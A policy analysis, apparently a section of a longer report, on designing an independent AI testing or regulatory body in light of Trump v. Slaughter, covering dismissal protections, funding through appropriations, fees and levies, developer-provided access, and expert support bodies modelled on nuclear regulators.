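The ruling settles only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says similar provisions elsewhere are on "precarious legal footing". The NRC writes binding rules, grants and revokes licences, and imposes fines, so its commissioners seem unlikely to keep their protection. Protection for the leaders of an AI regulator with power to demand information, issue orders or penalise developers would fail for the same reason.

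The Federal Reserve is the exception. Roberts left open whether it belongs to a separate historical tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to fire, keep her job during her lawsuit (Texas Standard). The Congressional Research Service reads *Cook* as upholding the governors' protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

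On either reading, the exception is of little use to someone designing an AI regulator. Sotomayor asked why concern about political interference should protect only monetary policy. The majority based its answer on history, and an AI regulator has no predecessor from the 1790s.

### What a designer can still use in the United States

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, noted that Congress may have given commissions broad powers because it expected them to be independent, and that the president now controls those powers. Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto and take them back. A Congress that creates an AI regulator should therefore assume that some future president will direct it. Congress can limit that president's influence by writing the main safety requirements into the statute, so that the president controls how the agency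 enforces them but cannot rewrite them.

Congress could still write for-cause protection into the bill. Courts have usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the agency intact, so the attempt would carry little risk. But the designer should assume the clause will fail and build the other protections to work without it.

**Protection for career staff** matters most to a testing institute, because the people who run the tests largely determine what it can report. Civil service law requires the government to give most career employees reasons for dismissal and lets them appeal. This protection is lawful today, but it is weakening. Gorsuch noted a 2026 rule that moves tens of thousands more positions into a category without these safeguards, on the ground that they influence policy. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears the appeals, is on Sotomayor's list of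 commissions at risk. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. A statute should state that staff who evaluate models do not hold policy positions.

The same reasoning might protect one senior official. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of certain "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those precedents in doubt too. A rule protecting CAISI's director from dismissal, which might have helped Collin Burns, would be vulnerable to legal challenge because a director runs an organisation and sets priorities. A chief evaluator whose only power was to sign and release test reports would be a better candidate for protection.

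**A body without executive power** has the firmest legal basis. Under *Slaughter*, Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and the ruling repeats an older distinction between enforcing the law and only investigating and informing. The existing example is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. An AI testing office built this way could publish findings about American models even if the White House objected. It could not stop a release, and giving it strong power to compel access to models could bring it under the president's control. Congress could also close it, as it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off funding.

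State law can still provide for-cause protection, because *Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution's rules for the federal government. California's constitution gives the five members of its utilities commission staggered six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them, for stated faults and by a two-thirds vote of each house. A state could give the leaders of an AI commission the same strong protection, but Congress could override the state's AI rules, and the commission would have trouble getting classified information.

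**Qualification rules** limit whom a president can appoint but don't prevent dismissal. A statute could require several years' experience in testing complex systems and forbid any financial stake in a developer. These rules still make dismissal less attractive, because the successor must meet them too. A president could get around them by installing an acting head who does not qualify, so the statute should also cover acting heads. Congress must leave the president a real choice, since presidents have long objected to qualifications that only a few people meet.

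**A fixed term without removal protection** is clearly lawful. The majority opinion describes it as the arrangement James Madison had in mind. A term can create an expectation that the official will serve it out, and presidents may respect that expectation. According to Gorsuch, the Securities and Exchange Commission generally stayed independent in practice, although its statute gave it no formal protection. But the expectation is weakest when the official has annoyed the president, which is when the official most needs protection. President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in the fourth year of a ten-year term.

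**A duty to give reasons or notify Congress** should make a dismissal more embarrassing, but such duties have a poor record. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again. After *Slaughter*, a president could also argue that a waiting period restricts the removal power. A duty to publish reasons promptly after a dismissal is easier to defend in court, and it would at least have produced an official explanation for Hanson's dismissal.

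**Quorum and voting rules** carry more risk for AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission acts. If a commission of five may have no more than three members from one party, a rule requiring four votes forces the majority to persuade at least one member from outside that party. But a president who fires those members leaves the commission unable to act until the Senate confirms successors. If this happened at the NRC, an unlicensed reactor would stay switched off. Frontier AI developers need no licence, so if it happened at an AI regulator, they would be free to do as they like, which may be what the president wants. These rules suit AI only if the statute makes developers wait for approval, or keeps existing duties in force while the commission cannot act.

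**A president's public promise** is the weakest substitute. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar with a wider proposal for AI oversight, suggests that a president could commit publicly to leaving an agency's leaders alone. Breaking the promise would hurt the president's reputation somewhat, but it would not give the dismissed official a case in court. A formal regulation would be stronger. During Watergate, a Justice Department regulation limited the grounds for dismissing the special prosecutor, and in 1974 the Supreme Court treated it as binding for as long as it remained in force. Revoking such a regulation is at least a public act, but a successor could do it on the first day, and it is uncertain whether a court would still enforce one against a president.

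If Congress wanted the strongest lawful arrangement, it could combine a regulator whose leaders the president can dismiss with a small testing office that reports to Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. The president could still order the regulator to ignore a dangerous test result, but could not easily stop the testing office from publishing it.

### Countries where dismissal protection is still lawful

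*Slaughter* has no force outside the United States, and other nuclear countries have kept their protections. In France, the head of state chooses three of the five members of the nuclear safety authority, including its chair, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament choose one each. Parliamentary committees can block the choice of chair by a three-fifths vote. Members serve one six-year term and can lose their seats early only in limited cases, such as a serious breach of duty. Dividing the appointments partly serves the same purpose as the American party cap, and it suits countries with more than two large parties.

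Japan's prime minister appoints the five members of the Nuclear Regulation Authority with the consent of both houses of parliament. They serve five-year terms, and the prime minister may dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law.

The EU protects some national regulators against dismissal, but has no specific protection for those that enforce the AI Act. Article 70 of the Act requires these authorities to be impartial but sets no term for their leaders and no limits on when a government may remove them. EU data protection law sets a minimum term of four years and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when the official no longer meets the conditions for the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary under an earlier version of that law, because Hungary had ended its data protection supervisor's term early by replacing the office with a new authority. An AI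 statute also needs to protect leaders from losing their jobs this way, since a government that cannot dismiss an official may try to abolish the post instead.

The level of protection therefore depends on which authority a government chooses. EU telecoms law also restricts the dismissal of a regulator's head and requires the government to make the decision public, so these safeguards apply if a country gives AI enforcement to its telecoms regulator. Spain instead created a new AI agency, whose president is the state secretary responsible for digital policy and AI. The head of the EU AI Office has less protection than either, because the head is a Commission official whom the Commission can move to another job.

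Britain's constitution allows Parliament to protect any official from dismissal, although a later Parliament can repeal the protection by an ordinary vote. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and the government can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it. The leaders of UK AISI have no comparable protection. The statute that ministers promised in January 2025 could give the institute's head the same kind of term and the same rule on removal. Congress cannot currently give the head of an American AI regulator the same protection.

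## Choosing who pays for the body

*Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal, but Congress still controls the regulator's funding. A president or minister who finds it awkward to dismiss an official can instead cut the body's staff and justify this as saving money. Companies have similar leverage over any body that depends on their payments. A designer needs to know who could reduce each source of income and whether anyone outside the body would notice.

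### Annual appropriations

CAISI depends on money that Congress appropriates one fiscal year at a time. For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. NIST may spend less than $10 million on CAISI, because the law sets no minimum. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. Its funding therefore did not grow while frontier developers released several generations of models.

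Congress's appropriations committees can freeze or cut the sum, and NIST's managers can spend less than the ceiling. The administration can delay the money after Congress has approved it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and policy offices, lists the agency's 2026 spending plan as under review by the executive branch. A legislature can limit some of this pressure. According to MeriTalk, the 2026 package barred agencies from closing a programme, relocating its employees or cutting more than 5 per cent of its staff or funding without congressional approval. Such a rule costs nothing, but it does not restrain Congress itself.

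CAISI has also drawn on the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace outdated computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the fund, announced $10 million for the institute in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer calls the money a loan spread over two years, and so puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million. Representative Haley Stevens called the $10 million a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

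CAISI's $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund was probably part grant and part loan. The fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment in February 2024, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay half, it owes $5 million, or six months of its appropriation. Borrowing suits a computer system that will save money later, but a testing team's salaries recur every year. Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte had unsuccessfully asked Congress for another $10 million in ordinary funding.

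The larger sums under discussion are proposals. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte sponsors, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The broader discussion draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan released in June would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorisation only allows Congress to spend the money, which comes from a separate appropriation that can be smaller.

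Obernolte himself called the $20 million insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment in committee to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. Transformer gives a procedural reason, which is that House rules stop a bill from allocating more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both explanations may be true, but the procedural one is more worrying for anyone designing a safety body, because a committee can settle its budget before the full House debates what it should do.

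The president's fiscal 2027 budget requested more than the bill would allow. Slides by Gates and Szakal show CAISI's funding rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while NIST's total, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress, would fall by 28 per cent. According to the slides, the increase is meant to speed up AI innovation, the global adoption of American AI and the country's "marketplace dominance". Some of the money would pay for tests of cyber and chemical or biological threats. Even so, a budget request can shift a testing body towards promotion without a change in the law. On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft.

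### Why the American and British figures differ

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer had earlier written that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios differ mostly because they use different figures for CAISI's budget. UK AISI puts its own budget at about £66 million a year, or $88 million at $1.33 to the pound.

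| American figure | What it counts | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the technology-fund money | 5.9 |
| $11.0 million | NIST's own baseline for CAISI | 8.0 |
| $10 million | The appropriation alone | 8.8 |

The lower two rows are better for comparing the money each body can expect every year, because the technology-fund money runs out. None of the ratios measures independence, since ministers could cut UK AISI's larger budget without passing a law.

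### Fees charged to nuclear licensees

Nuclear regulators get most of their money from the companies they oversee. A 2019 law requires the NRC to recover about 100 per cent of its budget through fees, after subtracting activities that Congress has excluded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out the calculation:

amount to recover = total budget − excluded activities = $971.5 million − $152.6 million = $818.9 million

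After a small adjustment for late payments, fees cover $818.8 million, or 84 per cent, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget. Of this, $188.2 million comes from service fees, which the NRC charges at $337 an hour for work on a particular application or inspection. The remaining $630.6 million comes from annual fees, which licensees owe whether or not they ask the agency for anything. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is $5,554,000, or $5,879,000 with the charge for spent fuel, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

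The split between the two kinds of fee protects the NRC better than the total amount does. Because 77 per cent of the fee income does not depend on the agency's decisions, it does not lose a customer when it issues a harsh inspection report. An agency that depended on application fees would have a reason to keep applicants happy.

Congress sets the total that the NRC may spend, even though the agency collects fees, so the NRC could not use extra fees to hire more inspectors without an appropriation. This makes the arrangement closer to an appropriation that industry reimburses than to income that the NRC controls. Licensees also have a reason to lobby for a smaller agency, since they pay for most of it.

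The president has also applied pressure through fee caps. Executive Order 14300, which ordered the overhaul of the NRC's rules, called for fixed caps on service fees, and the new fee rule introduces them from 17 August 2026 for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. If the cap for one review equals 10,000 hours of work, or $3.37 million at the current rate, and the reviewers find a problem that takes 2,000 more hours, the agency has to cover the extra $674,000 itself. A cap gives applicants a predictable price and discourages padding, but it also makes it expensive for the agency to raise difficult safety questions.

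Congress also uses the exclusions to pursue policy goals. This year they include $20.6 million for work on nuclear exports and innovation, and $19.4 million in overheads that the NRC leaves out of a discounted hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors. There is a fair case for the discount, because the first company to bring in a new design pays for groundwork that later companies use. But it means taxpayers subsidise one part of the industry through its safety regulator's accounts.

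Staff at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) record the hours they spend on each site or project, and the ONR bills the company for the cost. In recent years these charges have covered more than nine-tenths of its spending, and a small government grant has covered the rest. Billing by time suits an agency whose workload varies from site to site, but it encourages companies to dispute how many hours an inspector needed.

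The Department for Work and Pensions sponsored the ONR throughout 2025–26. In July the regulator announced (ONR 2026) that sponsorship would pass on 1 August to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which wants new reactors. That department was already a customer. In 2025–26 the ONR completed a project on high-temperature gas reactors for it, and the department also asked for an assessment of a Westinghouse design for which the company had not confirmed a start date. The law still limits ministers' directions in particular cases, but charging the industry did not protect the regulator from a change of sponsor, and the new sponsor has a direct interest in faster approvals.

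An AI body could copy nuclear regulators' mostly flat annual fee, provided the law gave companies a reason to pay. A reactor owner who refuses to pay risks losing its licence. CAISI and UK AISI have no licensees, so any contribution from a company would be voluntary, and the company could stop paying after a bad report.

### Companies that pay their own evaluators

A developer can instead hire an outside firm to test its models, which costs the public nothing but lets the developer put direct pressure on the firm. The Associated Press notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. This pressure can work without a threat, because an evaluator with two large clients may lose half its income if one leaves.

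The Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Licensing would help, because an auditor who signed a dishonest report could lose their licence, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters whether companies hire and pay their own inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Economists including Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, which assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

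The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. AI evaluations are also harder to check than chimney smoke, which a second team can remeasure, because two competent evaluators may disagree about what a model can do. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a pool still seems sound, since it removes the company's easiest means of pressure. Industry-funded self-regulation, as in American securities trading, also pools the money, but a private organisation of the regulated firms holds it.

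### A levy on five developers

A statutory levy requires companies to pay into a common fund, which pays the public body. A formula in law sets each company's share. The levy resembles the NRC's annual fee, which licensees also owe without receiving a particular service, but the public body does not have to bill the companies itself.

The table divides a budget of $100 million a year, as in the House draft, equally among five frontier developers and, separately, among the 54 American nuclear plants. The last column groups the plants by the roughly 20 companies that operate them, the largest of which, Constellation, runs 12.

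| | Five developers | 54 plants | About 20 nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | $20 million | $1.85 million | $5 million |
| Largest payment | $20 million | $1.85 million | $22.2 million |
| Increase for the others if the largest payer leaves | 25% | 1.9% | 29% |

If a payer with share *s* of the total leaves and the budget stays the same, the others' payments rise by:

increase = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

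If five developers pay equal shares of a fixed $100 million budget and one stops paying, the other four must each pay $25 million instead of $20 million, a rise of 25 per cent. If the law fixes each company's payment rather than the total, the body loses $20 million, a fifth of its income.

The cost is trivial for a large developer. A $20 million share of the $100 million levy is 0.1 per cent of $20 billion in annual revenue, which is less than the biggest developers now earn. If the AI regulator cost as much as the whole NRC, each of the five developers would pay $194 million, or just under 1 per cent of that revenue. A developer with revenue of $1 billion would pay 2 per cent under the $100 million levy, but that is a better argument for a graduated formula than for no levy.

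The danger is dependence on a few payers. The nuclear industry is also more concentrated by company than the number of plants suggests, and Constellation's share of a levy would be slightly larger than an AI developer's. But a nuclear levy is more secure because Constellation cannot move its reactors elsewhere. If it sold one, the buyer would inherit the levy, and closing a plant is a slow and public process. An AI developer could merge with a rival, fall behind the frontier, or move the part of the business that the law counts. There are also 19 or so other nuclear operators, so the average share is small, and losing a typical operator would raise the remaining payments by about 5 per cent.

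A developer that supplies a fifth of the budget may have influence without making threats, because managers planning next year's hiring and the legislators its lobbyists visit would know how much money would be lost if it left. Dividing the levy by revenue would be fairer to small companies but could give the largest developer even more influence. If one developer earned half the industry's revenue, it would pay $50 million, and its exit would double everyone else's bill.

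### Protecting the levy from its payers and from government

The formula should be in the statute, so that neither the body nor the companies can negotiate it. The European Union learned this when Meta and TikTok sued over the fee it charges very large online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting the two companies' fees, because the European Commission had laid down the method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error.

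That fee has another flaw that AI would make worse. The Digital Services Act caps each platform's payment at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit pays nothing. Frontier developers can lose money while their revenue grows fast. A levy based on revenue, or on spending on computing, would be harder to avoid, although a company could still move revenue between subsidiaries. The law should assess the whole corporate group and keep charging a developer for a full year or two after it leaves the levy's scope.

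A multi-year reserve gives the legislature time to repair the formula. Suppose five developers each pay a levy of $24 million a year, and the body spends $100 million of the $120 million collected. After five years the reserve holds $100 million, before interest. If one developer then leaves and the others' payments don't change, income falls to $96 million, and the reserve could cover the $4 million gap for 25 years. If two leave, the gap is $28 million and the reserve lasts about three and a half years. Building the reserve costs each developer an extra $4 million a year.

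Governments are also tempted to take money from the reserve. Congress rescinded $100 million from the Technology Modernization Fund in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk. A statute can allow only the body to spend the reserve, but a later legislature can change that. Capping the reserve at one year's spending would make it a less attractive target, and the law could return any excess to the payers.

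If the treasury collects the fees, the body's staff stay out of arguments over bills. Examiners who don't know which companies paid late have one less reason to treat those companies gently. The treasury might hold on to the money, so the law needs to require an automatic transfer to the body on a fixed date.

Automatic funding can fail if the head of the body refuses it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees American lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. Congress cut the maximum transfer by almost half that summer. An American AI levy should pay out without a request from the body's head, so that the head cannot turn down money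 in this way. This matters more now that a president can probably dismiss that head at will.

Even with a levy, the legislature still decides how large the body should be. It could set the total for five years at a time, adjusted for inflation, and require a public vote to reduce it early. A determined majority could still cut the budget, but it could not do so quietly by leaving the amount unchanged while prices rise.

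### Free access and computing

An AI body can be financially independent and still rely on companies for things it does not pay for. To test a closed model, its staff need the developer to run the model for them, often with some safeguards switched off, and they need enough usage to repeat difficult tests. If one evaluation used $100,000 of computing at list prices, 40 evaluations would cost $4 million, two-fifths of CAISI's appropriation. Free credits from the developer are therefore worth a great deal to a small body, and they do not appear in its budget.

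The company can restrict the testers' work without refusing them anything. It can give them access two days before a release instead of two weeks, or set a usage limit that rules out the longest tests. Each choice may have a sensible explanation, such as a shortage of chips, and outsiders would see only a less thorough report.

Nuclear reactor operators must give the NRC's resident inspectors an office, which creates little dependence because the operator has no right to take it back. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to supply access, technical help and a minimum amount of computing for tests, all free of charge. This is safer than accepting them as gifts, even though the company bears the same cost. Without such a legal duty, the body should set aside money to pay list prices for ordinary use.

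Public computing helps with models whose weights the testers can obtain. UK AISI has had priority access to government supercomputers, which lets it run open-weight models without asking the developers for anything. Public computing helps much less with closed models, since developers rarely hand over the weights.

A developer's political support can also become a gift. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent examiner, and CAISI plainly needs the money. But if CAISI's budget grows mainly because a company it tests lobbied for the increase, its managers have a reason to stay on good terms with that company. A body in that position can publish a register of everything it receives from developers, including the estimated value of credits, the days of access and any conditions attached. The register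 should also list access the body requested but did not get.

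## Technical support and advisory bodies

An AI body with secure funding still has to check what developers tell it. Nuclear regulators have the same problem, because a reactor's operator has the drawings, the test data and most of the engineers who understand the design. Japan's former regulator, NISA, never solved it. Better regulators get analysis from people who do not work for the operator. Some work for a technical support organisation, an expert body that gives the regulator independent analysis but does not make its decisions. Others work inside the regulator or sit on a committee that reviews its work.

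### Checking a company's calculation

Suppose a company has to show that a reactor's fuel would survive a broken cooling pipe. The NRC has long limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) in such an accident. The company runs a computer simulation and reports a peak of 1,950 degrees. Checking the company's arithmetic would catch only arithmetic mistakes, so the regulator's experts simulate the same accident with their own model of the plant, using a different program and their own assumptions about how fast the water drains. If they get 2,000 degrees, the regulator has some reason to believe the company. If they get 2,300, the regulator asks the company to explain the gap, and either side may be wrong.

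The method depends on a legal right to the design data, on simulation tools and experiments that the operator does not control, and on experts who can make a career without working for the operator. It also depends on the regulator having to make a decision, such as whether to grant a licence, that requires knowing which number is right.

An AI institute can similarly test a developer's claim that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, with its own prompts and tools, and for longer than the developer did. The right of access matters even more to AI evaluators than to nuclear experts, because evaluators who lose access to a closed model have nothing left to test, while nuclear experts who lose contact with the operator still have their simulation of the plant.

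### Where nuclear regulators get their experts

Countries have arranged this in four main ways. The table splits the first of them, the separate institute, into its French and German versions.

| Source of analysis | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Does it publish its advice? | Does it sell to industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate institute: IRSN, France, until 2025 | The government | The state and nuclear operators, plus contract income | Yes, as a rule, from 2016 | Yes, including radiation badges for workers |
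| Separate institute: GRS, Germany | Its shareholders | Mostly federal ministries, project by project | Research reports, yes; other advice depends on the client | Mainly public clients, but some of its owners sell inspections to industry |
| In-house experts: Japan since 2014 | The Nuclear Regulation Authority | The state | Largely, through the authority's public meetings and reports | No |
| National laboratories: United States | The contractors that run them for the Department of Energy | The NRC, project by project | Usually, as NRC technical reports | Yes, under conflict-of-interest rules |
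| Review committee: Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, United States | The NRC's commissioners | The NRC | Yes, in public letters | No |

France set up the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) in 2002, largely from a unit of the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the state body that had developed French reactors. The nuclear safety authority, ASN, sent IRSN a question, IRSN wrote an opinion, and ASN decided. Because separate organisations wrote the opinion and the decision, outsiders could compare the two. ASNR, the authority that has since replaced both bodies, counts 399 pieces of work that IRSN delivered to ASN in 2024 (ASNR, 2025). The weakness of the arrangement was that IRSN answered to several ministers, including those for energy and defence.

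Germany's GRS is a non-profit company. The federal government owns 46 per cent of it, technical inspection associations own another 46 per cent, and two states own the rest. It has kept operating since Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, partly because it also studies foreign reactors and waste disposal. A company that depends on commissions can lose them after an unwelcome report, although a ministry that stopped ordering work would have to find the same expertise elsewhere.

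Japan also had a separate support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which was founded in 2003 and carried out inspections and analysis for NISA. In 2011 the Japanese press reported that the organisation had based some inspection documents on drafts by the companies it was inspecting. A legally separate expert body can therefore be as dependent on industry as the regulator it serves. The Nuclear Regulation Authority absorbed the organisation in March 2014 and gained several hundred technical staff, which probably helped it resist pro-nuclear pressure. But Japan no longer has an outside body of comparable size that could contradict the authority. The authority's main substitute is to hold its decision meetings in public.

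The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) buys much of its analysis from national laboratories such as Sandia and Idaho. These laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, and they also do paid research for reactor companies. The NRC limits these conflicts of interest through contract rules and its own research office, whose staff choose the questions and check the answers.

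This protection has weakened. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy and the defence department. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, some commenters objected that the data might be classified and that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had told senators in May that if the Department of Energy tested a fuel, the NRC would not repeat the tests. Reusing tests saves money, and sound data are useful whoever collects them, but the Senate committee that designed the NRC in 1974 wanted it to do more than evaluate the promoter's studies.

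Evaluating them well also takes experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell warned at the same hearing that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, and had hired 59.

### The case for and against the French merger

In February 2023 the French government announced that it would combine IRSN's technical skills with ASN's. The government, which wanted new reactors, said its aim was to strengthen ASN's independence and resources, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The National Assembly voted against the plan that spring. The government then introduced a separate bill, which Parliament passed in 2024, and the merged body, the ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025. It handles licensing, inspection, analysis and research, and its 2025 budget is €380 million,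 including its own receipts.

Olivier Gupta, the director general, argued for the merger in the annual report that ASN (2025) published two months later. He wrote that the authority was independent of both operators and government, and that research would now inform the expert analysis behind each of its decisions. The merger also moved IRSN's reactor experts from an institute under ministers' authority to an agency that ministers cannot instruct. A single organisation should lose less time passing questions back and forth, which matters because France is about to review several new reactors.

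The main objection to the merger came from the trade unions. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a paper by one of France's largest union confederations, argues that the body that takes a decision should not control the risk assessment behind it. The paper points out that health and environmental agencies elsewhere accept this principle. The merger can do harm even if nobody orders a false result, because an analyst whose director must soon announce a decision knows which conclusions would be awkward, and may soften a sentence or leave a doubt for the next report.

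A second worry was that the recipient of the expert opinions would alone set the conditions for publishing them. This objection appeared in a December 2023 text on the bill posted by the CGT's federation for environment and public works staff (FNEE-CGT, 2023). The bill left those conditions to the new authority's internal rules, which the authority could later change.

The law tries to preserve the earlier separation between expertise and decision-making within the new authority. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing on the reform noted that the law expressly requires this separation. The law also requires a scientific council and an ethics committee. Parliament's science office, OPECST, receives the authority's annual report before the public does.

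The reform involved creating a single computer system, which the ASN annual report calls "colossal and costly" in the short term. It also broke up IRSN, moving some of its work to the armed forces ministry and some to the CEA, which operates nuclear facilities itself.

France's merger of its expert body, IRSN, with its nuclear regulator, ASN, made the experts more independent of ministers but less independent of the regulator. Japan lost little by the same move, because its support body had been a poor check on anyone. France lost more, because IRSN had published opinions that readers could compare with ASN's decisions. The best sign that the merged authority keeps expert assessment separate from decision-making would be a case where it published an expert opinion and then overruled it, giving reasons. An AI regulator under a ministry that promotes AI should not copy the merger, because that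 would bring the experts closer to the minister.

### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a small group of part-time experts who review the NRC's work on reactor safety. In 1956 an earlier version of the committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in a letter that it lacked the information to be sure that Fermi 1, a fast reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe at that site. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and kept the letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act. The law required the committee to review every power reactor application and the AEC to publish the committee's reports, except for classified parts. Fermi 1 suffered a partial fuel melt in 1966 that harmed nobody.

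The NRC's commissioners appoint the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), up to a legal limit of 15. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the agency's staff, reports directly to the commissioners and holds most of its meetings in public. The ACRS reminds listeners at its meetings that it speaks only through its published letters, so a remark by one member is not the committee's view. The commissioners can reject its advice, but the letter stays on file and can be used in later court or congressional hearings.

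Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025), tells the NRC to reduce the reactor committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to have it concentrate on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The president could not close the committee because a statute requires it, but the administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 other advisory bodies, according to Riddle's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (NPR, 2026).

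Over the years the NRC's own rules had given the committee more work than the statute does, and the NRC could take that work back without asking Congress. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the planned change as "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The version published on 17 November 2026 has a milder purpose, which is to focus the committee on what matters most. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives the details:

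- The NRC no longer has to send the committee applications to renew a reactor's licence.
- The committee loses its review of the agency's safety research, which it carried out every three years.
- It can no longer recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days.
- Its reviews do not cover emergency planning outside the plant or physical security.
- It must have at least seven members. It has had nine over the past year.

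The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, endorsed the rule in an NRC announcement, republished as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). A bill described in *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger, 2026) would go further and end the compulsory review of every reactor application. It has passed the House and is waiting in the Senate. Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, argues that the committee was essential in 1957 because the government had few experts of its own, but that reviewing everything now delays the reviews of new technology (Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger, 2026). Democrats objected to the bill (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill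 limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

Harshbarger has a point about repetition, since a committee will probably learn little from reviewing the tenth copy of the same reactor. But her argument depends on the agency's in-house expertise, which Crowell says the agency is losing. The NRC estimates the savings at only about $390,000 a year, or 0.04 per cent of its budget, so speed has to justify the change.

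The rule is most harmful when nobody has raised a problem, because a committee limited to novel issues could overlook a familiar weakness in an old design. The Fukushima reactors, for example, were of a 1960s design, and their backup power was placed too low. The commissioners may still refer such a matter to the committee, but the committee exists to question their judgment.

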